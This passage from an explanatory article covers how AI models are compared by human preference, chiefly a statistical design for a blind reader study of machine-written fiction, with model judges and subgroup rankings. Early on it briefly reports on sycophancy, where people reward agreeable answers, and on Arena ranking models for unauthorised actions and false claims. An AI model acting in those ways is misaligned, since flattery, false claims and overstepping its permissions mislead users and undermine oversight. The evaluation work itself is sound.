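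The failure of Yupp, a rival, supports the argument that popularity isn't enough. Yupp also let people compare models for free and sold evaluations to AI developers. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying developers, but announced on March 31, 2026 that it was closing because it hadn't found enough demand, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

Despite Yupp's closure, the money could still come from somewhere other than the companies being ranked. The French government has a project, compar:IA, that collects people's preferences between models in French. Public funding would remove Arena's particular conflict of interest, but a government might favour its own country's models, and it would have to keep paying as the cost of testing rose.

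Changing who pays also wouldn't change what the votes measure. Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to democracy and tells voters they are guiding AI towards their values. The experiments on sycophancy give some reason to doubt this, because people may vote for an agreeable answer without wanting AI to agree with everyone.

In October 2026, Arena began to measure some of what votes miss by ranking models on unauthorised actions and false claims. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first results and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). When Arena announced its latest funding, it said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe and behaves as people expect. Developers may care even more about how their models rank for honesty than for pleasant answers, so Arena's independence from its customers will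 matter more too.

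## How can a fair comparison of subjective quality be designed?

Suppose an app uses a language model to write short stories for its subscribers, and the model's developer has just released a successor. The app's team wants to know whether the new model writes better stories. They may not be able to tell from a public ranking, because its voters and prompts could be quite unlike the app's subscribers and prompts, and trying five prompts in the office could easily give the wrong answer. They could run their own study for about £2,000, but they need to make several decisions before anyone reads a story.

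### Readers, prompts and stories

The team first has to decide whose judgment counts. The stories are for subscribers, so the judges should be people outside the company who read short fiction for pleasure. A literary magazine would have more reason to hire an expert panel.

The prompts should be a random sample of the requests that subscribers send. If the team picked prompts on which the old model had disappointed them, the sample would contain too many of the old model's weak spots and few of the new one's.

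A model writes a different story each time, so a single story per prompt may be unusually good or bad. The team therefore generates six stories from each model for every prompt and pairs them at random, without discarding weak ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for how much the smallest difference a test can detect shrinks when each model answers each question several times. More stories per prompt average out the variation between stories, but the team needs more prompts to learn how the models handle other requests.

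The team gives both models the same instructions and uses dated versions that won't change during the study. Stories must be 400 to 600 words long, since readers might otherwise favor longer ones. If a story falls outside that range, the team has the model try again and reports how often this happened. Because of the limit, the team could miss an improvement that appears mainly in longer stories.

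Readers see the stories labeled only "Story A" and "Story B". The team deletes any greeting or offer to revise, because such habits can reveal which model wrote the story. Software randomly decides which story comes first in each pair and shuffles the pairs, so that the same pairs don't always come last, when readers are tired. Readers pick the better story or call a tie, which counts as half a win for each model. They also mark whether they would have been glad to receive each story, so the team can judge each story on its own as well as against the other.

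### How many judgments?

Suppose the team cares about the difference if readers prefer the new model at least 55% of the time. They want an 80% chance of detecting an advantage that large, which statisticians call the study's power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good models. The number of independent judgments they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784

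The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a vote that is equally likely to go either way, and 0.05 is the gap between 55% and 50%. Because the gap is squared, a 60% win rate would take 196 judgments to detect, while 52% would take 4,900.

But judgments from the same reader aren't independent. If the new model writes more dialogue, a reader who loves dialogue will tend to choose it again and again. Suppose each reader judges 20 pairs, and any two of a reader's judgments have a correlation of 0.1. The team then has to multiply 784 by

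1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That gives about 2,270 judgments, or 114 readers. Each reader's 20 judgments contain as much information as 6.9 independent ones. If each reader judged 100 pairs, that would rise only to 9.2, and it could never exceed 10 however many pairs they judged. Recruiting more readers is therefore usually better than asking each one for more judgments. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) showed this with simulated studies, in which statistical power fell sharply when a few people made all the judgments, even though the total number was the same.

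Judgments on the same prompt can also be correlated. If the new model is especially good at ghost stories, for example, every vote on a ghost-story prompt is more likely to favor it. If this correlation is also 0.1, six judgments per prompt add 5 × 0.1 to the multiplier, which becomes 3.4, and the team needs about 2,670 judgments. It could collect 2,700 from 135 readers, using 450 prompts with six judgments each.

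Each prompt can contribute at most as much information as ten independent judgments, so with fewer than about 80 prompts, no number of readers would be enough to reach the target. Karpathy's poll on GPT-4.5 used only five prompts.

The analysis has to allow for this clustering too. If the team treated all 2,700 judgments as independent, two equally good models would appear to differ about 29% of the time instead of 5%. One remedy is to estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole readers and whole prompts rather than single votes.

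The 0.1 correlations are guesses, which the team should check in a small pilot. For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate the whole study many times and count how often it detects a difference they built in. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) did this for 24 systems, with each listener judging 30 pairs in random order. The simulations showed that 80 listeners would give a 90% chance of detecting the built-in difference, and the researchers recruited 106. Many earlier studies were too small. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a leading language-technology conference in 2019 used three workers and 100 items, which could reliably detect only large differences.

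### Deciding in advance what would count

Before collecting any votes, the team writes down what each possible result would mean. With the planned sample, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, which suggests these rules:

| New model's share of wins | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 53.5% or more | Readers prefer the new model |
| 48.5% to 51.5% | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 46.5% or less | Readers prefer the old model |
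| Anything else | Inconclusive |

In the second row, the whole margin of error lies between 45% and 55%. If the true win rate is 55%, the study still has a one-in-five chance of measuring a win rate below 53.5%.

The team should also fix the number of readers in advance, so that nobody stops the study when the new model happens to be ahead. They should also set a rule for excluding careless readers, such as those who can't answer a simple question about the plot, and name any subgroups they plan to report. Someone who checks twenty kinds of story afterwards will probably find one on which the new model seems to win clearly, even if the two models are equally good.

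### Adding a cheap model judge

A model judge could compare thousands of extra pairs at little cost, but its biases could distort the result. Prediction-powered inference is a method that uses a small human sample to correct them. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, explain how to use it to compare AI models. The calculation is

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on a random subset

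Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of stories and picks the new model's story in 62% of them. People judge a random 1,000 of those pairs and pick the new model's story in 53%, while the judge picks it in 61% of the same 1,000. The human figure is 8 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 62 − 8 = 54%.

The benefit is a smaller margin of error. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the pairs and the human judgments are independent, the estimate is 54% ± 2.4 points. The human votes alone would give 53% ± 3.1 points, which doesn't quite rule out a tie. The judge adds about as much information as 600 more human votes would.

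How much a judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and people's. If people judge n items out of N, the combined data have an effective sample size of

n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

This formula is for a refined version of the method, which gives the judge's scores less weight when they are less informative. Based on simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, using the judge isn't worth the effort.

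These thresholds are hard to meet for fiction. When people and the judge each choose the new model about half the time, ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the share of pairs on which they agree. The table applies the formula to 10,000 pairs, of which people judged 1,000.

| Judge agrees with people on | ρ² | Effective number of human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 64% of pairs | 0.08 | 1,080 |
| 73% | 0.21 | 1,240 |
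| 78% | 0.31 | 1,390 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 1,790 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2,360 |

Arawjo's recommended minimum corresponds to about 82% agreement. Even the best judges of creative writing reached only 78% on *LitBench* and 64% on LongJudgeBench. Unless a pilot shows unusually high agreement, the team would probably do better to put its effort into recruiting readers. The method is more promising for tasks with clearer criteria. Boyeau and colleagues increased their effective sample size by about 50% when they measured the accuracy of image classifiers.

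Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, note that the gains are often small in practice, partly because a judge may be informative about some items and misleading about others. For example, if a judge's scores tracked readers' opinions on mysteries but not on comedies, it could work better to use the scores only for mysteries. Xu and Sun propose a way to find such subsets.

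The correction also requires people to label a random subset of the pairs, since a convenient batch of easy ones would hide the judge's mistakes. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 human labels per condition and refining the judge's instructions on separate data. Most versions of the method assume that earlier votes don't affect which pairs people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends it to rankings where the pairs are chosen as votes come in.

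The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, uncorrected judges produced false findings most often when a standard measure of their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant.

Arawjo gives an example with simulated data in which a new instruction makes a model's writing plainer, shorter and better. The judge favors longer writing, so it scores the two versions almost equally, with the new one 0.08 points lower out of 25. Its agreement with people is 0.83, which most researchers would find reassuring. But after the scores are corrected using 15 human labels per version, the new version leads by 1.43 points, close to the true improvement of 1.5.

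### Results for different groups of readers

An overall win rate can hide a disagreement between, say, younger and older subscribers. One solution is to recruit enough readers from each group to report their results separately.

Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, runs a comparison of chatbots called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models. The researchers recruited people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, forming 22 groups. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models, then picked an overall winner and compared the models on four qualities. The researchers weighted the results to match census data.

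Models' ranks varied most with age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Chance would change some ranks, but it should affect all three kinds of group about equally, so it probably doesn't explain why age had a larger effect.

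How often participants called a tie also depended on the question. 10% did so when picking an overall winner, but 65% did so for trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because few of their conversations tested those qualities. About 72% of conversations were requests for information, so HUMAINE's rankings are weak evidence of how well models write fiction.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments. Yet some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. Both can be true because a small average difference can reorder nearly tied models. The app's team could therefore learn which model to offer older subscribers by default, but a subscriber's age would hardly help predict which of two stories they would prefer.

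Prolific also tried to predict individual choices from the conversations, using measures such as length, flattery and quality scores from a model judge. Accuracy never rose much above 66%. Nobody knows how much of the rest is stable personal taste and how much is inconsistency, because Prolific hasn't yet asked the same people to judge the same conversations twice. Repeating two pairs for each reader in the fiction study could give a first indication.

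Preferences may also vary by language. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages and found that votes agreed much more within a language than across the whole site. Some languages had as few as 50 votes for 52 models, so part of that agreement may be due to chance.

Separate results for different groups of readers are expensive. Reading 20 pairs of 500-word stories takes about 80 minutes, or perhaps 100 with the questions. At HUMAINE's rate of £9 an hour, 135 readers would cost about £2,000 before fees. Measuring three age groups with the same precision would cost about £6,000. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups would take twice as many readers per group as the original study, because both results are uncertain.

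### Rankings for a prompt or a person

Another approach is to rank models separately for each prompt. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers behind Arena trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes. Given a prompt, it predicts a Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models without seeing their answers. These scores give the predicted chance that one model beats another on that prompt.

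The system predicted that OpenAI's o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much worse at suspenseful horror stories. It can also average its predictions over a collection of prompts, such as one user's history. It needed only 100 to 250 prompts to produce a stable ranking because it had already learned from votes on similar prompts, whereas an ordinary category ranking takes thousands of votes.

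Frick and colleagues tested the method by sending each Arena prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, their best version scored 1389, against 1364 for the best single model. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles, so choosing a model for each prompt helped modestly.

This wouldn't replace the fiction study, because the system can't score a new model that has no votes. Once the model had votes, the system could suggest which kinds of story it handles best. The system's "personal" rankings use a person's prompts but predict what Arena's voters in general would prefer, so two people who send identical prompts get the same ranking even if only one of them likes ornate prose.

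In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) instead ranked models separately for each of 115 active Arena users, using each user's own votes from 2023 data. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that overall rankings fail most users, but chance may explain much of the result. Users averaged 59 prompts across 20 models, so a typical user saw each model only about six times. With so few votes, a Bradley–Terry fit can give an extreme score to a model that happened to win every time, while Elo starts all models at the same score and adjusts gradually.

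*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each model on each kind of prompt. In an example with five older models, the estimated order changed with the length of the prompt. For long prompts, however, the order of several models was too uncertain to rely on, so an app that switched models at every apparent change in rank would often be reacting to noise.

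A single public list can also make room for minority tastes. If most readers like plain stories, plain-writing models could fill the top ten places and leave nothing for readers who like ornate ones. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ranking that prevents a large group from being shut out like this. If enough users prefer some lower-ranked model to everything in the top k, the list has to change. The share of users needed is proportional to 1/k, so smaller groups can claim a place as the list gets longer.

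The best method depends on what someone wants to know about the new model's stories:

| Question | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do readers in general prefer them? | Blind pairwise choices by a sample of the intended readers, on many prompts | The average can hide opposite tastes |
| Are they better crafted? | A blind panel of editors or writers who explain their choices | Panels are small, and their members often have similar training |
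| Did an update make them worse? | New and saved stories from the same prompts, mixed together and judged blind | The saved prompts may not trigger the fault |
| Do they suit one particular reader? | That reader's own prompts, judged blind, with the number fixed beforehand | A few prompts can reveal only large differences |
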